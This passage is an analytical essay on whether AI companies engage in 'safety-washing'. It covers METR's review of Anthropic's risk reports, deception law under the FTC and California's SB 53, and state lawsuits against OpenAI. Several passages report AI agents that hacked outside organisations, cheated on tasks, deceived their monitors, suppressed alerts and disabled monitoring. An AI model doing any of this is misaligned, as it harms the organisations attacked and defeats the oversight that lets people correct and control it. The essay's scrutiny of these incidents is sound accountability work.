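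METR takes donations and no payment for its evaluations, but it needs companies to keep giving it access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its relationships with companies had affected the process, and that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. This admission makes METR easier to trust, but it is probably still somewhat gentler than a hostile critic with the same access would be.

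METR's reports of 5 November, from a separate project that began before the October arrangement, give an idea of what outsiders can find. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

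*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private wording about the speed-up from AI. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

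The public statement matched what Anthropic thought most likely, so it was not a lie. But it left out how close the estimate was to a doubling in the rate of progress, which Anthropic's own policy treats as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's staff therefore knew of an important uncertainty that the public version hid. This is modest evidence of safety-washing, of a kind that critics working only from published texts almost never obtain.

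The comparison is also evidence in Anthropic's favour, because the company gave METR the private version and let it publish the results two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. A company determined to hide the difference would have refused or delayed.

The redactions reduce how much credit Anthropic deserves for this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. A sincere company would also have the second reason, but an insincere one could use both to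 remove whatever embarrassed it. However, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them, so Anthropic could not have done this unnoticed.

### Disclosures that embarrass their author

A company can send a similar signal by publishing something unfavourable about itself, which uses hardly any computing power and delays no product. For example, OpenAI admitted in the Astra system card that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Such an admission can damage the company's reputation, and an insincere company publishes safety work only to improve its reputation. A sincere company gets something in return, because outsiders can suggest remedies and rivals can avoid the same mistake.

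Zvi thinks risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often reveal things that are embarrassing, alarming or both. An alarming finding, such as a model's ability to find weaknesses in banking software, might still help sell the model. An admission that the company's own monitoring missed something is better evidence of sincerity, because it is embarrassing and doesn't help sales.

It also matters whether the facts would have come out anyway. KTVU's list of incidents from 2026 includes three similar disclosures. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion a week earlier. Anthropic announced on 30 July that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about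 it.

Google's disclosure is the weakest evidence of candour, because a newspaper was already asking questions. OpenAI was unlikely to keep its attack secret once the victim had noticed it. Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence, because the company searched for its own failures and published what it found. However, it may have expected questions after OpenAI's announcement, and it did not name the organisations.

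A calculating company could also admit to small faults to make readers trust its larger claims. Zvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be very hard for xAI or Meta to game, and he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too if they chose. An embarrassing admission is therefore most convincing when it weakens the document's main conclusion. If a system card concludes that a model is safe to release, admitting a flaw in the tests behind that conclusion is more convincing than admitting a page of minor errors that don't affect it.

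## What happens when the charge is put in legal form?

An essayist can accuse a company of safety-washing in vague terms, but a government lawyer who sues the company has to identify a statement, explain whom it was likely to mislead, and offer evidence that the company can challenge. The company may also win, which bears on the objection that the charge can never be refuted. In 2026, at least twelve American states sued OpenAI, partly over what it had told the public about safety.

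### The American test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that enforces federal consumer protection law. In its Policy Statement on Deception, the FTC (1983) listed three elements:

1. A company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is "material", meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do about a product.

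The FTC (2016) was still using this test 33 years later. Under it, the FTC doesn't have to show that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone was actually deceived.

A company is not safety-washing if it honestly but wrongly claims that its filters will stop anyone from using its model to design a weapon. Under the FTC's test, it may still have deceived its customers, because the claim was false. The FTC also treats an objective claim as deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for it, since customers assume that it had one. A company that never tested its filters could therefore be liable for calling them robust, even if they turned out to be.

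A company is not responsible for every misreading. The FTC quotes an old ruling that a baker may sell "Danish pastry" made in America, although a few people may think it comes from Denmark. But if a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one, even if only a significant minority of reasonable consumers would read it that way.

Fine print and accurate body text may not correct a false headline, because people may read only the headline. This is a problem for Anthropic, which published a report headed "The technical problems of AI safety are solved" and explained further down that they are not. Anthropic's best answer would be that the FTC judges a statement aimed at a specialised audience by what that audience knows, and that people who read such reports can be expected to read past the heading.

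Materiality is a bigger obstacle. The FTC presumes that claims about safety are material, but its examples concern the safety of the product a customer is buying. Someone who wants a chatbot to draft emails may not care whether the company would halt development of a future model. Many readers of safety frameworks are regulators and investors, who aren't acting as consumers. The FTC also limited its 2016 policy to commercial speech, and a company could argue that an essay about superintelligence doesn't qualify. Consumer law could therefore easily miss a company that deceived only a regulator, even though it covers honest mistakes that are not safety-washing.

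### Why vague documents are legally safer

The FTC generally does not pursue puffery, meaning boasts that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. A café that claims to serve the best coffee in the world has not stated a fact that anyone would rely on.

Under this rule, a safety publication carries the least legal risk when its wording fails the breach test, meaning that no outsider could describe a violation in advance. If Amazon used weaker encryption than the standard it names in its framework, a lawyer could point to a false statement. xAI's claim to have "appropriate" security standards would be much harder to prove false. A lawyer who wanted to protect a company would therefore remove the details that let outsiders check it.

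Puffery doesn't always work as a defence, though. The FTC rejected it from a company that had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the company's other exaggerated claims led buyers to take the phrase seriously. Whether a word is puffery or a factual claim can also depend on context. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the example of "sandboxed", which may be harmless puffery in some contexts. But a business that reads in a sales presentation that its AI agents will run in a contained environment could reasonably expect them to stay there.

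The FTC also says that a statement made to deceive buyers cannot count as puffery, and that a company can be liable for an opinion it does not honestly hold. So although intent is not one of the three elements, it matters for the vaguest statements. To punish a company for an empty boast about how much it cares, the government may need evidence that the company was insincere, which critics usually lack.

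### California's rule on false statements

A company can violate California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, without misleading a customer. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids frontier developers to make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such a statement about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The rule covers more than formal documents, so a statement in an interview or essay could break it.

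A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The rule would not cover a false claim that a chatbot gives teenagers good advice, however much harm the claim did.

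The rule has an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", and a company must meet both conditions. If its engineers had tested the weapons filters as well as anyone knew how, an honest but false announcement would probably qualify. If its managers believed in the filters but had never asked for a test, they would have good faith without a reasonable basis. If they had refused to open a contractor's report of a weakness, they would struggle to show either. The rule is close to the idea that safety-washing requires people in authority to have known of the gap or avoided looking for it, although the rule also covers some carelessness.

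The good-faith exception covers only statements. SB 53 separately penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, and its text provides no good-faith defence for this. A company that honestly misreads its own precise promise could therefore be penalised, while it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to take "appropriate" measures. SB 53 somewhat limits this incentive to be vague by requiring each framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds and the use of outside evaluators. A large developer must also publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework. xAI changed "would" to "may" without a clear explanation before the law took effect, and could not do so as easily now.

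Legislators weakened the bill as they drafted it. They added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Only the Attorney General can sue. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one could break the rule on false statements without facing a penalty under this law.

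A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* feared that companies would respond by avoiding the subject of catastrophic risk. Large developers can't avoid it altogether, because they have to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. But they don't have to write essays or answer journalists' questions, and a cautious lawyer might well advise them not to. OpenAI, at least, seems to find the law tolerable. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the state to strengthen SB 53, although it had opposed an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

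### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 and its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said the company is "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI's defence is that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. This depends on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking that ability, which OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of completing tasks autonomously.

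Under SB 53, this dispute raises two questions. The first is whether OpenAI followed its framework, which depends on what the words required and what the model could do, not on OpenAI's sincerity. The second is whether OpenAI misled people about its compliance, and here it could rely on the good-faith exception. It disclosed its interpretation in the safety report, although on page 29, and that is evidence of good faith. A judge would still have to decide whether the interpretation was reasonable.

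A court could decide what one sentence in OpenAI's framework means, which is easier to settle than whether the company takes the framework seriously. No case has reached a court, so the allegation remains unproven. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have followed.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called a violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. He said companies "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice and communicate honestly about it.

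### The suits over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes "How we think about safety and alignment", the online strategy document that MIRI's critic accused of doublespeak, as evidence of a deceptive campaign to market ChatGPT as safe. But the sentence Florida quotes, in which OpenAI calls safety "core to our mission", is weak evidence because OpenAI can call it puffery. Florida would do better to argue that the sentence misled people in combination with more specific assurances, such as those OpenAI gave to parents.

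Florida also makes allegations about testing that are much easier to prove or disprove. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state says that OpenAI evaluated its GPT-4o model for only one week, that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time, and that the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks later admitted the process had been "squeezed". Emails and testimony could settle these allegations. But even if they are true, they show deception only if OpenAI had given customers a different impression of its testing.

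The Florida suit against OpenAI and Altman has not got that far. Dickerson (2026) reported in September, in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, that a federal judge had returned it to the state court where it began. That ruling settles only which court will hear the case.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws. The suits are mainly about ChatGPT's safety for its users. According to TheWrap, the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence and of misleading users about the risks. They also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and instructions for self-harm and violence.

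Only part of the states' case concerns what safety frameworks cover. According to an Associated Press report carried by Arab News, the states say that OpenAI undermined safety in pursuit of profit while misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. They also mention AI agents that hacked other companies, and Idaho refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". All eight states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices. Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and work on self-improving models until further safeguards are in place.

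OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, and that outside experts review its policies and the chatbot's behaviour. It also said it was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July attack on Hugging Face. The Associated Press noted that all the allegations may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. The new version might reduce the need for a court order, but it would not make any earlier false statement true. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

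The claim about testing will be hard to prove if it depends on the word "adequate". A promise to run a particular test before every release would be easier to check, because OpenAI either ran it or didn't. The states could still argue that OpenAI had no reasonable basis for its reassurances, which would make the test results and the staff's objections relevant.

Texas followed with a lawsuit in October, alleging that OpenAI had marketed an undertrained product as reliable and safe. OpenAI told FOX 7 Austin that it had worked closely with experts and wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company" (*Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). In November, Oregon sued for at least $2 billion and an order to stop OpenAI "misrepresenting the safety and age-appropriateness" of ChatGPT (Engadget, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*).

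The eight October suits were still pending in mid-November, and they may never produce a verdict. In August, Meta ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media by agreeing to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. If OpenAI settles too, it may change its products and pay a large sum without any court deciding whether its statements were deceptive.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

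California's suit comes closest to the charge of safety-washing, because it concerns how OpenAI develops and tests its models. Officials had been preparing for legal action since August, when a coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI that the Hugging Face attack might have broken consumer protection laws. The coalition demanded that the company preserve all relevant documents and protect employees who reported wrongdoing, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

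On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. He alleges that OpenAI had actually developed models that cheat on tasks, try to deceive the systems monitoring them and attack other companies.

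CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and with constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. The claim of constant oversight should be checkable against OpenAI's logs. Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them is crucial to a charge of safety-washing, but it matters less in a consumer protection case, where a misleading assurance is generally enough.

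OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. OpenAI may have a fair complaint about California's choice of defendant, but if it did promise constant oversight, its rivals' similar problems do not make that promise accurate.

Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. He cites its October report that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research paper which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that expects prosecutors to quote its admissions has a reason to make fewer of them. But these disclosures could also help OpenAI in court, since it would be harder to claim that people who had read them were misled. They would help less with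 customers who saw only the reassurances, because in the FTC's view an accurate label does not excuse a deceptive advertisement.

CBS News reports that the suit's legal grounds are public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public, and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Even in California, which passed SB 53, the best-known case about a frontier developer's safety claims therefore appears to rest on older law. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he challenges. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that he also seeks civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. If each of a million misled Californians counted as one violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

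### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October, the day the eight states sued, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking for potential consumer protection violations but declined to say more (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

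The other known details come from an unnamed source who spoke to Axios. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the source said the FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, privacy policies and some marketing materials. It also plans to seek testimony from the companies' top executives and send demands to third parties. Brinsa reports that METR is among the organisations the FTC intends to ask.

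The FTC has accused neither company of breaking the law. In early October, Brinsa noted that the agency had not said which products or period it was examining, or whether it was building a case about deception or unfairness. Its reported interest in marketing materials suggests a deception case, because the agency would need public statements to compare with the companies' internal records. Those records could show what the companies knew about their models' behaviour and when they knew it. Critics working from published documents have mostly had to guess at this.

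To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show that a practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh it. The FTC could win without finding a misleading sentence, so a victory would not show that either company was guilty of safety-washing.

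## Can the charge ever be refuted?

If a state sues OpenAI for deception, OpenAI can win. Defenders of AI companies could object that no company can win the same argument in public, because critics treat whatever it does as more proof of bad faith. The objection has four premises:

1. Safety-washing is a charge about motive, which outsiders cannot observe.
2. If a company publishes nothing about the dangers of its models, critics call it negligent, and if it publishes a lot, they call that safety-washing.
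3. If a company pauses its work, critics call the pause marketing.
4. An accusation that fits every possible observation gives no information about the company.

If all four are true, the charge is unfalsifiable, which is the fault that many critics find in the companies' own documents.

Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) comes close to the second and third premises when it argues that "almost every version of the pitch sounds suspicious" when AI companies describe their technology. If companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear hypocrisy or fear-based marketing. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei describes a "crisis of trust" in which people always suspect companies of planning some new way to harm them. He adds that most people now think it deceptive to say that AI will cure cancer, so optimistic claims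 also draw suspicion.

Neither Axios nor Amodei concludes that the accusation is meaningless. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize the prediction that AI will destroy the world as unfalsifiable, but they do not say this about the charge of safety-washing.

### Motive and knowledge

The charge is only partly about motive. It also depends on what people at the company knew or avoided finding out, and knowledge leaves more traces than motive does, such as a dated internal report of a failed filter. Outsiders rarely get such records, though METR did get one when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. Evidence that bears on the charge can therefore exist, even though it is hard to obtain.

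Some critics avoid the difficulty by leaving intentions out of the charge. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* describes ethics-washing as a situation in which a company's ethics amounts to pages about its values, while product plans, release cycles and partnerships determine what it does. A company could refute this version of the charge by pointing to a decision that its published principles changed.

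Bietti also thinks focusing on intentions is unhelpful. In the longer version of her article, part of *Technology Ethics in Action* by Green, McNealy and colleagues (2021), she asks instead how far a company's in-house ethicists may go in questioning their employer. Suppose a facial recognition system identifies white people more accurately than black people. If the ethicist can recommend correcting the system but cannot ask whether the police should use it at all, Bietti thinks the work loses much of its value. Outsiders can investigate the limits of an ethicist's job more easily than sincerity.

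Her main complaint is that some critics engage in "ethics bashing", treating ethics as nothing but corporate cover or as a rival to law and political action. She points out that anyone who condemns a company's ethics board is making a moral argument, and so cannot consistently dismiss moral argument. Similarly, a critic who calls a safety framework inadequate must have some idea of what an adequate one would contain, and so cannot also hold that all talk of safety is public relations.

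Bietti still concludes that much of the companies' internal ethics work is a façade, for three reasons. First, it does little good, because the company sets its limits. For example, she attributes IBM's decision in 2020 to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition to political pressure after the death of George Floyd, not to the company's ethics process. Second, it loses much of its worth as moral inquiry if people do it to please an employer. Third, even if they do it in good faith, it can persuade the public that a contested practice has become acceptable.

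The third reason is almost irrefutable, because neither good faith nor good work would answer it. But it depends on how the public reacts, which researchers could test. Bietti's example is the Facebook Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts but does not control the algorithms that select what users see. A researcher could describe the board to one group of people and not to another, then ask both whether they want the government to regulate Facebook. If both wanted it equally, that would count against Bietti's view.

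The charge of safety-washing is a charge of insincerity, so a company that proved its good faith would refute it. The company's models could still be dangerous, however. Berjon argues that well-meaning people have caused most of the misery in human history.

### Silence, publication and pauses

Critics sometimes attribute opposite conduct to the same motive. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with American cigarette makers, whose executives met in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. The cigarette makers spread doubt about a danger and AI companies publicise future ones, but he thinks both were protecting their business. A reader commenting on Newport's *Dear AI Companies* makes a similar comparison with oil companies, which concealed the harm they did, and thinks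 AI companies advertise harm "for presumably the same goal", to attract investment.

A theory that companies say whatever is profitable can explain their behavior whether they deny a danger or admit it. To make the theory testable, its proponents have to say beforehand which will be profitable. They might say, for example, that talk of distant dangers is good for business and talk of present harm is not. AI companies would then be expected to write a lot about extinction and little about, for instance, the effects of chatbots on teenagers, which anyone can check by counting pages.

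Some critics have objected both to a safety policy and to its loosening. When Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. She also called the change a way of showing that Anthropic was "open for business". These two remarks are consistent, because a company that valued a policy only for marketing would drop it once it became a burden. If Anthropic kept a commitment despite a heavy burden, that would be evidence against her view.

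The second premise also depends on treating many critics as one person. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Emily Bender, who regards the companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Collman and colleagues, by contrast, want companies to warn people more clearly. Anthropic cannot satisfy both, but evidence about how dangerous the models are could show either opinion to be wrong.

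Complete silence is a good defence against the charge of safety-washing. A company that claims nothing about safety may be negligent, but it hasn't misled anyone about how careful it is. Mistral, which had no published safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it, is an example. A company that publishes only its good test results, however, gives a misleading picture.

The third premise describes some critics accurately. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode treated the news that Anthropic had called for a pause as "a lot of free marketing". That suspicion is reasonable, because calling for a pause is far easier than pausing. DRJ, a trade publication, similarly argues that Anthropic uses the safety documents it publishes with each model to advertise the model's power.

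An anonymous commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, goes much further in the same discussion as kouteiheika. The commenter doesn't think the companies believe their own warnings, and thinks they do "all the things you'd do if your goal was" to convince investors that they are sincere. On this theory, a sincere company and an insincere one would behave the same way. No pause or disclosure could change the commenter's mind, so the defenders' objection succeeds against this version of the charge.

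*Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop* makes a different complaint that is easy to confuse with this one. The op-ed calls the companies' bleak predictions "morally indefensible" but allows that the companies may believe them. A company could not answer this complaint by proving that it was sincere, because the complaint doesn't depend on insincerity.

### Combining the evidence

The fourth premise is true of a claim that fits every observation equally well. But a claim can be compatible with every observation and still be very improbable. A coin weighted to land heads nine times in ten could land tails ten times in a row, but a fair coin is nearly ten million times more likely to do so. Likewise, an insincere company could do anything a sincere one does, but it is less likely to do the expensive things.

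The likelihood ratio for a piece of evidence is its probability if a document is safety-washing, divided by its probability if the document is sincere. A ratio above 1 supports the charge, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. To combine several pieces of evidence, a critic multiplies the starting odds of safety-washing by each ratio.

Suppose that a critic begins with even odds and learns four things about a company. The ratios here are invented:

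| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of safety-washing afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Vague wording | 1.3 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| Suspicious timing | 1.1 | 1.43 to 1 | 59% |
| A broken specific promise | 5 | 7.15 to 1 | 88% |
| A costly pause | 0.25 | 1.79 to 1 | 64% |

The critic ends up about 64% confident in the charge, which is reason for suspicion but hardly proof. A critic who treats the pause as no evidence gives it a likelihood ratio of 1 instead of 0.25 and stays at about 88%.

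The accuser may have a good reason to ignore a particular pause, for example that it cost the company almost nothing. The charge becomes irrefutable only if the accuser would ignore any pause, however expensive. A second pause, independent of the first and equally costly, would lower the critic's confidence in the charge to about 31%, but the accuser's would still be 88% after ten such pauses. The best way to tell which kind of accuser someone is would be to ask them, before the next pause, what sort of pause would count as evidence against the charge.

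An accuser who dismisses every pause cannot consistently hold it against a company that it never pauses. Suppose that 40% of sincere companies and 10% of insincere ones would make a pause like this, which gives the ratio of 0.25. Then 60% of sincere companies and 90% of insincere ones would not, so failing to pause has a ratio of 1.5. Starting from 50%, a pause lowers the probability of safety-washing to 20%, and failing to pause raises it to 60%. If the accuser instead thinks that both kinds of company are equally likely to pause, then neither pausing nor failing to pause is evidence.

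The calculation assumes that the four pieces of evidence are independent given whether the company is sincere. For example, it assumes that among sincere companies, those that have broken a promise are no more likely to pause than the others, and that the same is true among insincere ones. This could easily be false, since a newspaper might expose the broken promise and embarrass the company into pausing. If 30% of insincere companies and 40% of sincere ones would pause after such a story, the pause has a ratio of only 0.75, and the critic ends at about 84%.

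Defenders can make the claim of sincerity just as irrefutable. They can attribute vague wording to an immature science and a broken promise to changed circumstances. They can call a pause responsible, or say that a company that carries on is keeping less careful rivals from taking the lead. These explanations are sometimes true, but a defender who always accepts them will ignore the broken promise in this example and end at about 26%. The accuser at 88% and the defender at 26% know the same four facts, but each ignores the one that counts most against their own view.

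Defenders can also question the critics' motives. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, agrees that ethics-washing deserves contempt, but warns that people who blame AI for everything may be flattering themselves. He calls this "us-washing", because the faults people condemn in AI are often their own. He is right that critics have motives too, but those motives don't change whether a company broke its promise, and a company that dismissed every critic on this ground would be making an accusation of its own that no critic could refute.

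### A charge that a company could answer

A critic can make the charge refutable by naming a document, a claim in it and a fact that contradicts the claim. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) shows how to do this for the accounts that companies give when they revise their safety frameworks, such as changelogs and announcements. It examines whether these accounts tell readers what changed.

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks and matched each commitment to its counterpart in the next version. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, how strongly it bound the company, or what would happen after a bad test result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that that specific commitment had changed, and in which direction.

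Eight of the revisions that Zhu traced came with a company's account of what had changed, and together these revisions contained 392 material changes. The accounts did not mention 118 of the changes (30%) and gave only the general subject of another 134 (34%). Companies also seemed more willing to disclose changes that strengthened a commitment. Their accounts failed to identify 52% of these, compared with 70% of the changes that weakened, removed or moved one.

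For example, an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework tied one threshold to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version mentions only "historical rates", yet the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A critic can quote the announcement alongside the changed wording. Google DeepMind could answer by showing that the number still appears elsewhere in the framework, or that the announcement referred to other levels that it had sharpened.

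The results could have favoured the companies, and some did. When Google DeepMind next revised its framework, it strengthened ten commitments and weakened or removed six. In its first revision, Anthropic identified weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones. Zhu has published the data and promises to correct any entry a company shows to be wrong.

A company could fairly object to how the study's coding was done. Zhu was the only human coder, and the others were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, although Anthropic's policy is one of those under study. Two of the models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account had identified a change fully or only in part.

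Zhu also draws no conclusion about intent, since the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about what they have added. The study shows a gap between what companies announced and what they changed, but not that anyone knew of it. To show safety-washing, a critic would also need evidence of intent, such as a draft changelog from which a manager had deleted the bad news. A narrow charge is easier to refute partly because it accuses the company of less.

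Companies are partly responsible when they cannot refute a charge of safety-washing. The vague commitments that Stelling and colleagues criticised hurt honest companies as well as their critics, because a company that promised only "appropriate" security has no clear way to prove that it kept that promise.

### The "bludgeon" objection

In 2023, a reader of Vaintrob's post on safety-washing raised a related objection. The reader argued that critics of greenwashing can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The reader fully expected companies to safety-wash, since marketing is always cheaper than the real thing, but worried that people would use the word as "a bludgeon against anyone who doesn't agree with your personal opinion" about the best approach.

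Vaintrob called this a good point and wrote that she did not want to create more bludgeons, but she doubted that people know the correct approaches to the climate or to humane farming as well as the reader implied. Another reader, who had studied the Fair Trade movement, gave her some support, reporting that large companies' involvement seemed to have weakened the movement's standards and led to more weak certificates.

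She also distinguished between three people who might work on making an AI system less sexist. The first hopes to learn how to control what such systems say, so that later ones do not kill everyone. The second thinks sexism matters for its own sake. The third finds AI safety too hard, and works on sexism because it is easier and the public will call it safety. She thought only the third was likely to cause confusion and harm.

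The reader replied by describing a fourth person, who has considered the arguments about extinction, finds them flimsy and works on the dangers of existing systems. This person can honestly claim to be making AI safer, but others could still accuse them of safety-washing. The reader shared this person's view and liked Vaintrob's suggestion that people should say "existential safety" when they mean preventing extinction.

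The reader's objection is strong when the accusation is about someone's choice of research. The third and fourth researchers might publish identical papers, and an outsider could not tell which was avoiding the hard problem. A critic who called both safety-washers would be wrong about one, and that researcher could not prove it.

The objection is much weaker when the accusation is about a specific claim. If a company announces that its model gave fewer sexist answers on a particular test, other people can run the test. Finding out whether OpenAI gave its superalignment team a fifth of its computing power doesn't require knowing how to control superintelligence. But if a company claims that its approach will make superintelligence safe, nobody can check that yet, and a critic can fairly say only that the company is claiming to know more than anyone does.

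Vaintrob had already recommended something similar in her post. She wanted critics to judge organisations on the merits of what they do and to explain why the work they advertise does too little about the danger.

### Does the charge discourage disclosure?

Defenders can also object on practical grounds that if companies receive more abuse for publishing than for keeping quiet, they will publish less, and everyone will know less about the dangers.

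Suppose a company has an embarrassing test result. It expects to lose 10 points of public trust if it publishes the result and 4 if it leaves it out, so it leaves it out. Critics could change this by being kinder to companies that admit faults. They could also stay just as harsh on admitted faults but make companies lose 12 points for leaving them out.

There is little evidence that these accusations make companies keep quiet. Fortune (2026) argues that voicing a fear about your own business is worse than saying nothing, because the audience remembers the fear. According to Fortune, Anthropic's warnings worked mainly on engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors, who would arguably have trusted its motives anyway. This suggests companies have a reason to keep quiet, but it doesn't show that critics have made any AI company do so. In the passage Willison quotes, Amodei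 says some people have urged Anthropic to run a cheerful marketing campaign, and he rejects the idea.

According to Zhu, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular survey of what AI developers disclose, found that transparency improved at first and then declined. We would expect such a decline if the objection were right, but competition and cautious lawyers could also explain it. In any case, large developers in California must now publish their frameworks by law, so harsh criticism would probably make those documents blander rather than make them disappear, and blandness would be harder to detect.

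Scoring companies on how fully they account for their revisions can accidentally favor a company that gives no account. xAI gives none, so Zhu could not calculate the share of changes left out. A careless ranking would omit xAI and put Microsoft last, because Microsoft's account did not identify 86% of the changes. Zhu avoids this by listing xAI's revisions in a separate group, marked as having no account.

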